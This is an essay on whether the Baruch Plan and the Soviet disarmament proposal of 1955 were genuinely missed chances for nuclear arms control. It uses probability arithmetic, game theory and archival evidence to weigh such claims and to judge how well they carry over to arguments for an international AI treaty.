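# Missed Opportunities in Arms Control History as a Guide for AI Strategy

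## What does it mean to say that a chance for arms control was missed?

A missed opportunity in arms control is an agreement that rival states could have reached and kept, would have gained from, and failed to make. Historians and campaigners apply the phrase mainly to three proposals from the first decade of the nuclear age: the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control; the Soviet disarmament proposal of 10 May 1955; and Open Skies, President Eisenhower's offer ten weeks later that the two powers photograph each other's territory from the air. The usual claim is that the governments had a real chance to prevent the nuclear arms race but didn't take it, and that everyone since has had to live with the weapons. The claim has been taken up in debates about artificial intelligence. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign called the Coalition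 for a Baruch Plan for AI, writes that humanity has lived with the consequences of the Baruch Plan's failure ever since, and that the window for an AI treaty between the United States and China is "narrow but real". In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for defusing serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Whether nuclear history should guide them is disputed. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

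### From the first bomb to the first test ban

The three proposals fall within a stretch of eighteen years.

- August 1945 to August 1949. The United States alone had atomic bombs. Its officials knew that the monopoly would end but, according to American Heritage's *Disarmament Conferences*, did not think the Soviet Union could build a bomb in the four years that the Americans had needed. A Soviet test proved them wrong.
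- 1946 to 1948. The new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and in June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch laid the American plan before it. The Soviet Union answered with a plan of its own. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse.
- November 1952 and August 1953. First the United States and then the Soviet Union tested thermonuclear devices, which draw on the fusion of hydrogen.
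- March 1953. Stalin died. His successors changed Soviet foreign policy fast, and the Journal of Cold War Studies, introducing *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, asks whether East and West could have arranged a settlement that year.
- June 1954 to May 1955. In UN disarmament talks, Britain and France put forward a comprehensive plan, and the Soviet delegation replied in the following spring with its proposal of 10 May.
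- July 1955. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met at Geneva, the first such summit since 1945. Eisenhower used it to announce Open Skies.
- November 1958 to September 1961. The three nuclear powers of the day (Britain had tested its first bomb in 1952) stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union then resumed.
- August 1963. Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the same three signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Tests underground stayed legal.

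During the talks, each side tended to describe them as a list of the other's refusals. In February 1958 a British minister, David Ormsby-Gore, gave the House of Commons sixteen Western proposals that he said the Soviet Union had rejected, from the Baruch Plan to a package from August 1957. In reply, the Labour politician Aneurin Bevan compared the exercise to "people who buy their libraries by the ton" (Hansard, 1958). Bevan had a point, because a refusal shows that a government rejected a proposal, but not whether the government that made it would have carried it out or whether it would have worked.

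### Five links

For governments to have missed a chance, five things must all be true.

1. Workable terms existed. Someone had drafted, or could have drafted with the knowledge of the day, an agreement with adequate verification, meaning the methods by which each side checks that the other is keeping its word.
2. The other side would have accepted those terms, and not merely agreed to go on discussing them.
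3. One's own government could have accepted and ratified them. For a treaty in the United States that takes a willing president and two thirds of the Senate, and in practice a military that does not fight it too hard.
4. The agreement would have held for long enough to leave both sides better off than the race did.
5. The chance did not return. If the parties struck much the same bargain a few years later, what they lost was time.

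The second, third and fourth of these are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Writers tend to argue for the one that interests them and assume the rest. One of the alternatives in Robert Dallek's *The Lost Peace*, according to Columbia Magazine's *Book Review*, is that Truman might have pressed Stalin for a new summit after the atomic bombing of Japan. This changes only Truman's decision and leaves open what Stalin would have done at the summit and whether any bargain would have lasted.

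The claim that one's own government could have acted differently also depends on what "could" means. The historian Melvyn Leffler has written about several Cold War moments as lost chances, but he also describes leaders so constrained by their own ideologies that they had little choice. A reviewer at Not Even Past reasonably asks whether, on that account, there were any opportunities at all. The answer depends on how much the historian is willing to change. Almost any treaty becomes possible with a different president, Senate and public mood, but if all three are held fixed, perhaps nothing was possible except what happened. A useful claim falls between these extremes and specifies what would have had to be different.

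### The arithmetic

Suppose a historian studies a case and gives each of the five links, for illustration, a 70% chance of holding. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The historian should therefore be fairly confident that the whole claim is false, even though each link is likely to hold. For the whole claim to have even odds, each link needs a probability of about 87%. At 90% each the total is 59%, and at 50% each it is 3%.

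The links are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities still gives the right answer if each estimate takes the earlier links as given. For Moscow, the question is then how likely the Soviet government would have been to sign the terms, supposing they were workable. Few people estimate that way. They judge each link by itself, and the product can then be badly wrong. If five links each have a 70% chance of holding when judged alone, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how the links are related. It would be 70% if they always held or failed together.

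On the whole, the dependence raises the figure, because the links share causes. Better relations between two powers make the rival more willing to sign, one's own legislature more willing to ratify, and both powers more willing to comply. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) stresses that political coalitions at home also shape what a government will offer abroad. Evidence that one government is willing is therefore often some evidence that the other is too.

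A rough model shows the size of the effect. Suppose relations are thawing half the time, when each link has a 90% chance of holding, and frozen the other half, when each has a 50% chance. Each link still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, or 31%, compared with 17% if the links were independent.

Some of the links also make others less likely, though. Strict inspection makes an agreement more likely to last but harder for a secretive state to accept. The political scientist James Fearon found a similar tension in how long states expect to deal with each other, according to the summary of his argument in the study notes at adambrown.info. A long future gives states more to lose by cheating, which steadies an agreement once they have one, but it also makes good terms worth more, so each side is tempted to hold out for them. The conditions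 that favour the first four links also make it less likely that the chance was gone for good, because leaders who want a deal badly enough to make it possible this year are likely to come back for it. If, in the same rough model, the chance fails to return 50% of the time in a thaw and 90% of the time in a freeze, with everything else unchanged, the total drops from 31% to 19%. Dependence still raises the estimate from one in six, but a historian who uses it to reach better than even would need to explain more.

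The claim that some opportunity was missed over a period of years is much easier to defend than the claim that a particular one was. If each of three independent episodes had a 17% chance of being a genuine missed opportunity, the chance that at least one was genuine would be about 42%. A writer who has grounds only for the broader claim should not use it to argue that a particular proposal was a missed opportunity.

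### When there was nothing to miss

The two links about what each government would have accepted depend on what the governments wanted. Political scientists classify these preferences with simple games. In the version relevant here, two states each choose whether to restrain their arms or build them, which gives four possible outcomes. The result depends on how each state ranks those outcomes. In the tables below, 3 is a state's best outcome and 0 its worst. The first number in each cell belongs to State A and the second to State B.

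In a Prisoners' Dilemma both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, but each is tempted to cheat:

| Prisoners' Dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by arming whether B restrains (3 rather than 2) or arms (1 rather than 0). B reasons the same way, so both arm and each gets 1, although each could have had 2 if both had restrained. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who both confess, though both would have received lighter sentences if they had both kept quiet.

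In Deadlock at least one side prefers the race to joint restraint. The standard version, with the numbers that Stanford's *Other Dilemmas* gives, has both sides preferring it:

| Deadlock | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the payoffs for joint restraint and for the race are swapped. Both states still arm, but they lose nothing by doing so, because an agreement would have given each of them 1 instead of 2.

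In the Prisoners' Dilemma, diplomacy can make both sides better off. Suppose the payoffs are amounts and the game repeats every year, with each side answering any cheating by arming from then on. A cheat collects 3 once and 1 in every later year, while an honest state collects 2 every year. Keeping the agreement pays as long as a government gives next year at least half the weight it gives this year. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the required weight rises to about 0.71. Verification therefore helps because the faster each side can detect a violation, the less patient the two governments have to be. Statesmen who had such an agreement within reach but bungled the inspection clauses or misread each other missed an opportunity. Fixing these mistakes would not help in Deadlock, because the penalty for cheating is a return to the arms race, which both sides prefer to the agreement.

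Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that if even one state prefers an arms race, no policy can benefit both states and the word "cooperation" does not apply. Oye also passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider common explanations before rare ones. An analyst who sees conflict should therefore first suspect this situation, known as Deadlock, and only then ask why two states failed to realise a common interest.

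The Prisoners' Dilemma and Deadlock look alike from the outside because both produce failed talks, growing arsenals, and speeches blaming the other side. They differ in the governments' private preferences, which governments have good reason to hide. Historians who agree on every public event can therefore still disagree about which game was being played. Larson (2000), in *Anatomy of Mistrust*, argues that Soviet and American leaders often had complementary goals and that mistrust kept them from agreements they should have been able to reach, which makes their relations similar to a Prisoners' Dilemma. Evangelista, working from declassified American documents, calls the 1955 talks a Deadlock. A better account of what the diplomats' superiors wanted might settle that disagreement, but more detail about how the diplomats bargained would not.

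A finding of Deadlock applies only to particular terms at a particular time, because states' preferences can change. Oye lists military doctrine, ideology and the state of the economy among the things that shape them, and treats changing the payoffs as a strategy in its own right. A state that would rather race than accept one treaty may prefer a different treaty, or the same one with a concession on another dispute. One can still argue that leaders missed a chance to change what the other side wanted, but this is a larger claim, and it needs evidence that they had the means.

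The label matters just as much in arguments about AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Both tend to accelerate when the perceived advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risk looks larger. Their model assumes that one of the two countries is certain to build the technology, so cooperation means proceeding more carefully, and a joint halt is not an option. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

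*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, allows for neither side building, and the type of game then depends mostly on one disputed number, the probability p that the winner's system escapes control. Let W be the value of winning the race and D the size of the disaster if the system escapes. Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, and not building is worth nothing. Once p exceeds W/(W + D), neither side wants to build if the other holds back. If the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%. Above it, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which both sides like joint restraint best and each needs only assurance about the other. For lower values of p it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, unless p is very low and losing the race is less bad than winning it is good, in which case it is a Deadlock. Two governments that disagree about p may therefore see different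 games, and one may think both would be foolish to pass up an agreement that the other sees as a loss.

### A judgement about the past and a forecast

Campaigners for an AI treaty often go from saying that an opportunity was missed to saying that a window is closing, all in a single sentence. The first claim is a judgement about the past, while the second is a forecast that an agreement possible now will soon be out of reach. A window here is a period when an agreement is more likely than it will be later.

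A forecast that the window for a treaty is closing compares the odds of agreement now with the odds later, so it can be true even if the odds were always poor. If the chance of a treaty is 4% this year and will be 1% in five years, the window is closing, but a failure to sign this year will most likely turn out not to have been a missed opportunity. Two governments may also miss an opportunity when no window is closing, if they have a good and steady chance of agreement for a decade and fail to use it.

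Claims that a chance was missed and forecasts that a chance will soon be lost also rest on different evidence. Once archives open, a historian can sometimes read what both governments privately wanted in a given month, but can never observe what would have happened if they had signed a treaty. A forecast can be tested by waiting. If the parties reach the agreement after the supposed deadline, the forecast was wrong. If they never reach it, that alone doesn't show whether the window closed as predicted or was never open.

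Present-day warnings about AI rest on different claims. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that workable terms may stop existing for technical reasons. Building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, now takes huge data centres that satellites can see, but better algorithms and smaller chips could make the work too small to monitor within a few years. Guerreschi argues that political conditions for an American-led treaty may be better in 2025–2027 than at any foreseeable later time, which is mostly a claim about one's own government. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 300 prominent figures, calls for governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

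In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) treat technical sufficiency and political will as separate questions. They believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into force today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

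## Could the Baruch Plan have led to international control of the atom?

The Americans who designed the first scheme for controlling atomic energy separated the question of which terms would work from the question of which terms governments would accept, as Scher and colleagues now do for AI. They spent seven weeks on the first question and left the second to the diplomats. Their scheme became the core of the Baruch Plan. People who say the world lost its chance in 1946 may mean that Moscow could have accepted the plan Baruch put to the United Nations, that it would have accepted the gentler draft he started from, or that Stalin would have responded to a private approach a year or two earlier. Evidence against one of these claims often isn't evidence against the others.

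### An authority that owns the mines

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants. They were the chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company; Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb; and three company executives. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which most historians call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed a system with no precedent.

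The consultants started from the fact that most of the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel are also steps towards a bomb. If every country ran its own mines and plants and promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for, at every stage from the mine to the finished metal. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains why the consultants thought this hopeless. It would take a great many inspectors who knew the field as well as the people they were watching, and few good physicists would want to do police work. Having so many foreign inspectors would cause friction in any country, including the United States. And as long as rival governments ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others and have a reason to cheat first.

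Their answer was to make the dangerous activity itself the offence, so that nobody had to judge motives. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would

1. survey the world's uranium and thorium and take over the mining of both;
2. build, own and run every plant that made material fit for a bomb, whether by separating out the explosive form of uranium or by producing plutonium in a reactor;
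3. carry out all research on atomic explosives, so that no cheat could know more than its own staff did;
4. license governments and firms to do the rest, such as running small research reactors or generating power with "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel with something added that spoils it for bombs.

A government that opened its own uranium mine would be in breach the day it started digging, whatever it said the ore was for.

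The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would hold similar ones. They estimated that the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to matter, and that its rivals would use that year to prepare or to attack. Acheson and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, described the plan mainly as a warning system.

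In their first draft the consultants wrote almost nothing about how the United States would hand over its own bombs and plants, and members of Acheson's committee made them add it. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its army home and now relied on the bomb, so giving it up in one step would leave the Soviet army supreme. The consultants reluctantly complied, though they thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan. In the final version the Authority takes control of raw materials first, production plants later and weapons research last, and the Americans release their secrets at the same pace. Barnard and colleagues noted that the United States would have working plants on its soil throughout the transition, so it would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. In a covering letter, Acheson's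 committee said that American bomb production would have to end at some stage but gave no date. The committee also estimated that disclosing the secrets needed just to hold the negotiations might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, who had the Senate's trust, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal, and his largest change to their proposal was to add punishment for violations. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) listed five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material for one, seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. The treaty would fix the penalties, and no permanent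 member of the Security Council could veto them. Baruch argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", since a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch accepted that the ultimate penalty might be war. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalty clause as unworkable, and two of the service chiefs, Eisenhower and Nimitz, had doubts, but Truman approved it.

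Baruch moved the other way on mine ownership. His advisers included bankers and a mining engineer, and mining companies lobbied him against international ownership. He therefore asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with details that would vary from site to site.

The idea that the United States would disarm late and by stages came from Acheson's committee, although Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, lists as a feature of Baruch's version that American disarmament would start only once the plan was in force. Baruch was blunter than Acheson had been, saying that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones when a control system was operating effectively and the punishments were in place. Neither Acheson's committee nor Baruch specified the stage at which this would happen. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should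 not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

### Ban first or controls first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed his own treaty, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which reversed the order of the American plan. Governments would first promise not to make or use atomic bombs, and would destroy those they had within three months. Each would pass laws to punish its own violators. One committee would then discuss the exchange of scientific information, and another would discuss how to verify compliance. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

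Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so the ban would have disarmed it at once and left checks on everyone else for later. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, reminded the commission that earlier bans had failed. Thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas, he pointed out, and all the major states had gone on with their research, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report of the time from Papers Past. At the end of July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But with the veto intact, the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

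Each sequence left one side exposed for a time. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and stopped its bomb work while the Americans kept their arsenal until an unspecified stage. Under the Soviet sequence, the Americans would have destroyed that arsenal within three months and then hoped for a second agreement on inspection. Wu notes that the Soviets themselves admitted that nobody could guarantee the second agreement.

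At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report built on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a contemporary account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko was still asking for an early ban, while the majority thought a ban belonged in a general control treaty. The vote makes the plan look more successful than it was, because the ten did not include the Soviet Union, the government the Americans most wanted to restrain. The report stalled in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The commission wrote two more reports before it acknowledged the impasse in 1948.

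### Stalin's side of the file

For decades Western historians had to guess what Stalin wanted. In 2020 the historian David Holloway introduced a set of cables from Stalin's personal files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, and other records fill in part of the background.

Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb before there was an American plan for international control for him to reject. He started a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. On 25 January 1946 he met Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, in the Kremlin for an hour. According to Kurchatov's notes, translated in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path, and promised the scientists country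 houses and cars. The UN General Assembly had created the Atomic Energy Commission only the day before, without a dissenting vote, and Lilienthal's consultants had first met on 23 January.

In the autumn cables, Soviet officials discussed how to talk about control. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and looked as if it opposed verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov proposed a four-point resolution to the General Assembly, and the Americans attacked it for leaving out control. On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest a fifth point, a permanent system of control with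 special inspection bodies, placed within the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that the atomic inspectors should be separate from those for ordinary arms because the latter's work would be temporary.

That was a real change of position, but Molotov justified it by saying that the Soviets were losing the argument with the old one. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted his own bomb and also wanted to deny the Americans any political advantage from theirs. It made sense for him to criticise the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative, and the care he and Molotov took over the wording does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

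In the same weeks, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspection.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building his own bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American bombs. Holloway quotes these remarks from a 2009 book by Gromyko's son.

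The two halves of that remark fit different games. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, joint restraint might be worth 2 to Moscow, a race 1, and being the only one to hold back 0. The American plan required Moscow to restrain itself first and wait. If Moscow puts the chance that Washington will eventually disarm at *q*, accepting is worth 2*q*, which is better than racing only if *q* is above one half. A Stalin who was sure that Truman would keep his bombs would refuse, even if he would have liked a world in which neither country had any. In Deadlock, the race is worth 2 and joint restraint only 1, so he would refuse even if he trusted Truman completely. Gromyko's first statement sounds like Deadlock, and his second like a Prisoners' Dilemma without trust.

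Neither the crash programme nor the cables settle which it was. A government in either position would build bombs while there was no treaty. The Americans also went on building them, and tested one at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech. The cables begin four months after Gromyko's first refusal, so they do not cover the decision to refuse. In Holloway's summary of them, Stalin and Molotov never discuss terms on which the Soviet project might stop. This is some evidence that they never considered any, but such a discussion is unlikely to appear in cables about drafting. In his 1994 essay for the Wilson Center, Holloway wrote that the most important collections on Stalin's nuclear policy were still closed, and warned that single documents taken out of their files could mislead. He also advised caution with Gromyko's memoirs, and Gromyko is the source of the remark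 about Stalin, four decades after the event. Most importantly, the files cannot show how Stalin would have reacted to a different offer, because nobody made one.

### If Moscow had accepted Baruch's text

Stalin did have something to gain from a treaty. As the political scientist George Quester noted, it would have freed the Soviet Union from the danger of a sudden American atomic attack when it could not retaliate. The Soviet position also kept changing after the December vote. In 1947 the delegation offered periodic inspections of declared plants and suggested that the control body might decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control in the State Department, thought the Americans should have explored that phrase because it shifted the dispute from the Security Council veto to the powers of a control commission, a much less sensitive subject.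 Wu, who cites this example, blames Baruch for refusing to compromise. But Baruch had resigned after the vote, so if anyone missed an opening in 1947, it was his successors. Neither government ever drafted the compromise that Bechhoefer's argument supports.

There is strong evidence that the Soviet Union would not have accepted the plan. Gromyko said in July 1946 that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. His later offers on inspection did not address hidden plants, which the Americans feared most. Joseph Lieberman, whose 1970 history of the talks Wu relies on, estimated that Soviet leaders expected their atomic project to succeed within three or four years. Baruch's text would have required them to stop it and let foreigners run their most sensitive industry. A UN body in which the Americans had more friends than the Soviets did would then have decided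 when each stage was complete, and so when the Americans had to disarm. According to the Department of Energy's account, neither side showed any inclination to change its position during six months of debate.

Washington might not have gone through with the plan either. Bechhoefer believed that by January 1947 the Americans had demobilised so far that Soviet acceptance would have left them "naked". The veto clause would also have been awkward at home. The United States had wanted the veto in the UN Charter because the administration would not let other countries order American troops into action, and in 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee still expected every great power to oppose giving up the veto over the use of force. A treaty based on the plan would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not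 a basis for agreement". The claim that Moscow might have signed this text does not hold up, given what both governments would have accepted.

### If the Americans had offered the gentler text

Many admirers of the Acheson-Lilienthal report blame Baruch for spoiling it. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Bechhoefer thought Baruch's attack on the veto let the Soviets refuse for the wrong reason, because it looked like an attack on the whole postwar settlement and allowed them to avoid discussing mines and inspectors. Lieberman went further and suggested that Moscow might have softened its stand on inspection if Washington had also recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu calls this a hypothesis that nobody could prove or disprove at the time.

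The trouble is how little Baruch changed of what Moscow objected to.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Soviet position, 1946–47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | "Dominion", varying by site | Nations keep them |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | Nations keep them, with periodic inspection |
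| Punishment | Not covered | In the treaty, with no veto | National laws, and the Security Council with a veto |
| American bombs | Go at an unnamed stage | Go once controls work | Go within three months |

Punishment is the only row in the table that gives the Acheson-Lilienthal report an advantage over the Baruch Plan. The report asked more of Moscow on mines, and Gromyko attacked international ownership itself as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because he thought it would let a foreign body interfere in the internal life of states. According to Lieberman, the report's consultants were convinced that Soviet acceptance of their plan would cause another revolution in Russian society. In return, they offered Stalin a share in a technology he was already building.

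The dispute over the veto also mattered less than the speeches suggest. The consultants expected the other members to go to war if a government seized the Authority's plants, and a Soviet veto would not have stopped them. Dropping Baruch's veto clause would have removed an insult to the Soviets, but a government that cheated would have faced much the same danger.

Summerscales cites no document as evidence of Soviet interest in the earlier, gentler report. Finding one from the spring of 1946 would strengthen the case for a missed opportunity, but the case would still require a different president. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, says that Truman was not on board with giving up the stockpile and sharing its secrets with the Soviet Union, and the earlier report included both.

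### If someone had gone to Stalin earlier

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised the British and American bomb teams, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged them to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and to start discussing control while the Soviet Union was still an ally. They turned him down that September. In September 1945, shortly before he retired as Secretary of War, Henry Stimson gave Truman similar advice, urging him to approach Moscow directly rather than through an assembly of many nations. Stimson wanted to offer the Soviets a part in developing atomic energy, and to propose that the Americans stop making bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. Truman met the British and Canadian leaders first, in November, and Byrnes took their joint proposal to Moscow in December. Lieberman thought this sequence must have looked like a conspiracy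 to the Soviets. Oppenheimer also blamed the Americans for relying on UN forums with no real diplomatic power instead of dealing with Moscow at the highest level.

The strongest argument for Bohr's version is its timing. In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that the state of Soviet uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory". The programme was small, and Stalin put the country's resources into it only after Hiroshima. An approach in the summer of 1944 would have reached him when he had invested little in a bomb and still had an alliance to maintain. Little else in history would have had to be different. Roosevelt and Churchill would have had to change their minds, but they could have approached Stalin without the Senate's consent.

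However, Stalin already knew about the Anglo-American project from his spies, whose reports helped persuade him to start his own in the winter of 1942–43. If his allies had told him they were building a bomb, he would have learned only that they were willing to say so. It is hard to know how he would have interpreted that, but one later episode is not encouraging. In November 1945, Beria's service sent a physicist, Iakov Terletskii, to Copenhagen to ask Bohr a list of technical questions. Bohr, the most prominent advocate of openness in the West, told him nothing that the American government had not already published.

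Byrnes's trip to Moscow is a partial and poor test of Stimson's advice, because Byrnes brought a text that three governments had already agreed on and had no offer to make about the American stockpile. Still, it was an early, high-level conversation, and it produced only an agreement on procedure. The Soviets placed atomic energy last on a long agenda, agreed to a UN commission more readily than Byrnes expected, and insisted only that it answer to the Security Council. A month later Stalin gave Kurchatov his new orders.

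Neither Bohr nor Stimson had drafted an agreement with verification in it, so there were no workable terms for Stalin to accept. Private talks would have run into the same two questions on which the public talks failed: who would inspect Soviet territory and when the Americans would disarm. More trust might have made both easier to settle. The private approach is the strongest case for a missed chance, but partly because nobody made the offer, so the archives cannot show that it would have failed. It is fair to say that Roosevelt and Truman passed up an experiment that had little downside. But no one has produced the evidence a historian would need to say that they passed up international control, which is evidence that Stalin preferred a world without bombs to one in which he had his own.

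### After August 1949

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work that November. In 1945 Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had said twenty, and Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. Wu suspects that views like those of Groves and Byrnes encouraged American officials to think they could get international control on their own terms.

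The bargain of 1946 did not come back, and on this point the case for a missed opportunity is solid. The bargain depended on one government having all the bombs and nearly all the plants, and on the Authority being able to begin its accounts with almost nothing hidden.

It is much more doubtful that the agreement would have lasted. The consultants assumed that rich uranium ore was scarce enough for one body to control, and that denaturing would make fuel safe to leave in national hands. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than expected, which made control of the mines unworkable. In 1972 Wu reported that nobody had yet shown denaturing to work in practice. An Authority set up in 1947 would have had to renegotiate its powers within about ten years, while Washington and Moscow disagreed about almost everything else. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of a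 proposal Eisenhower made in December 1953, opened in 1957 to oversee nuclear materials, without the power to own the mines.

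## Was the Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955 a real offer?

For eight years after Gromyko's draft treaty of 1946, Soviet diplomats demanded a ban on atomic weapons first and an agreement on controls later. They dropped this demand in September 1954, when Andrei Vyshinsky told the UN General Assembly that his government would negotiate on the basis of the British and French plan of 11 June, which Moscow had at first rejected. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a full disarmament programme, much of it in the West's own terms. Four months later the American government placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position it had taken before that summer, in effect withdrawing them all.

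People who say that a chance for a disarmament treaty was missed in the 1950s are usually referring to this exchange. Whether they are right depends on how much of the programme Moscow sincerely meant, and on whether Washington would have wanted the treaty even with a government it trusted.

### What Moscow accepted

Britain and France designed their plan to get round the old quarrel over whether to reduce armies or give up nuclear weapons first. Governments would do both in linked stages, monitored by an international body, so that neither side had to disarm completely while the other waited. The plan went to a UN subcommittee in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated in private.

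*The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, shows how unsteady Soviet support for the Anglo-French plan was. In October 1954 the Soviet Union joined the four Western members in sponsoring a resolution, though some delegates denied that the two sides had come any closer, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 699th Meeting* (1954). In February 1955, the month Georgy Malenkov lost the premiership, the Soviet news agency TASS repeated the old Soviet demand for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. In March the delegation returned to the Anglo-French plan. By then both sides were writing out the plan in detail, and the fairest test of the May proposal is to compare it with those drafts, as reported by Clemens and Griffiths.

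| | Western drafts, March–April 1955 | Soviet draft, March 1955 | Soviet proposal, 10 May 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A one-third cut for all five | The Western figures |
| Base year for the opening freeze | 1954 | 1955 | 1954 |
| Nuclear weapons | Gone by the end of the second stage of cuts in ordinary forces; Britain and France later offered to start the ban three quarters of the way through the cuts | Gone at the start of the second stage | The Western timing |
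| Control body | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One, with growing powers |
| Moving to the next stage | When the control body reports that all is ready | On fixed dates | On fixed dates, a year per stage |
| Inspectors' access | Whatever they need to see | Sites on an agreed list | Much as in March |
| Posts to warn of surprise attack | None | None | At ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields |
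| Nuclear tests | No ban | No ban | Banned in the first stage |

Moscow gave way on the size of armies, the timing of the nuclear ban and the single control body, which had been the main subjects of the spring's argument, but not on what inspectors could see. The Western text let inspectors decide which installations they needed to enter, while the Soviet text required governments to agree on the sites in advance. A government with a secret bomb plant would be unlikely to list it.

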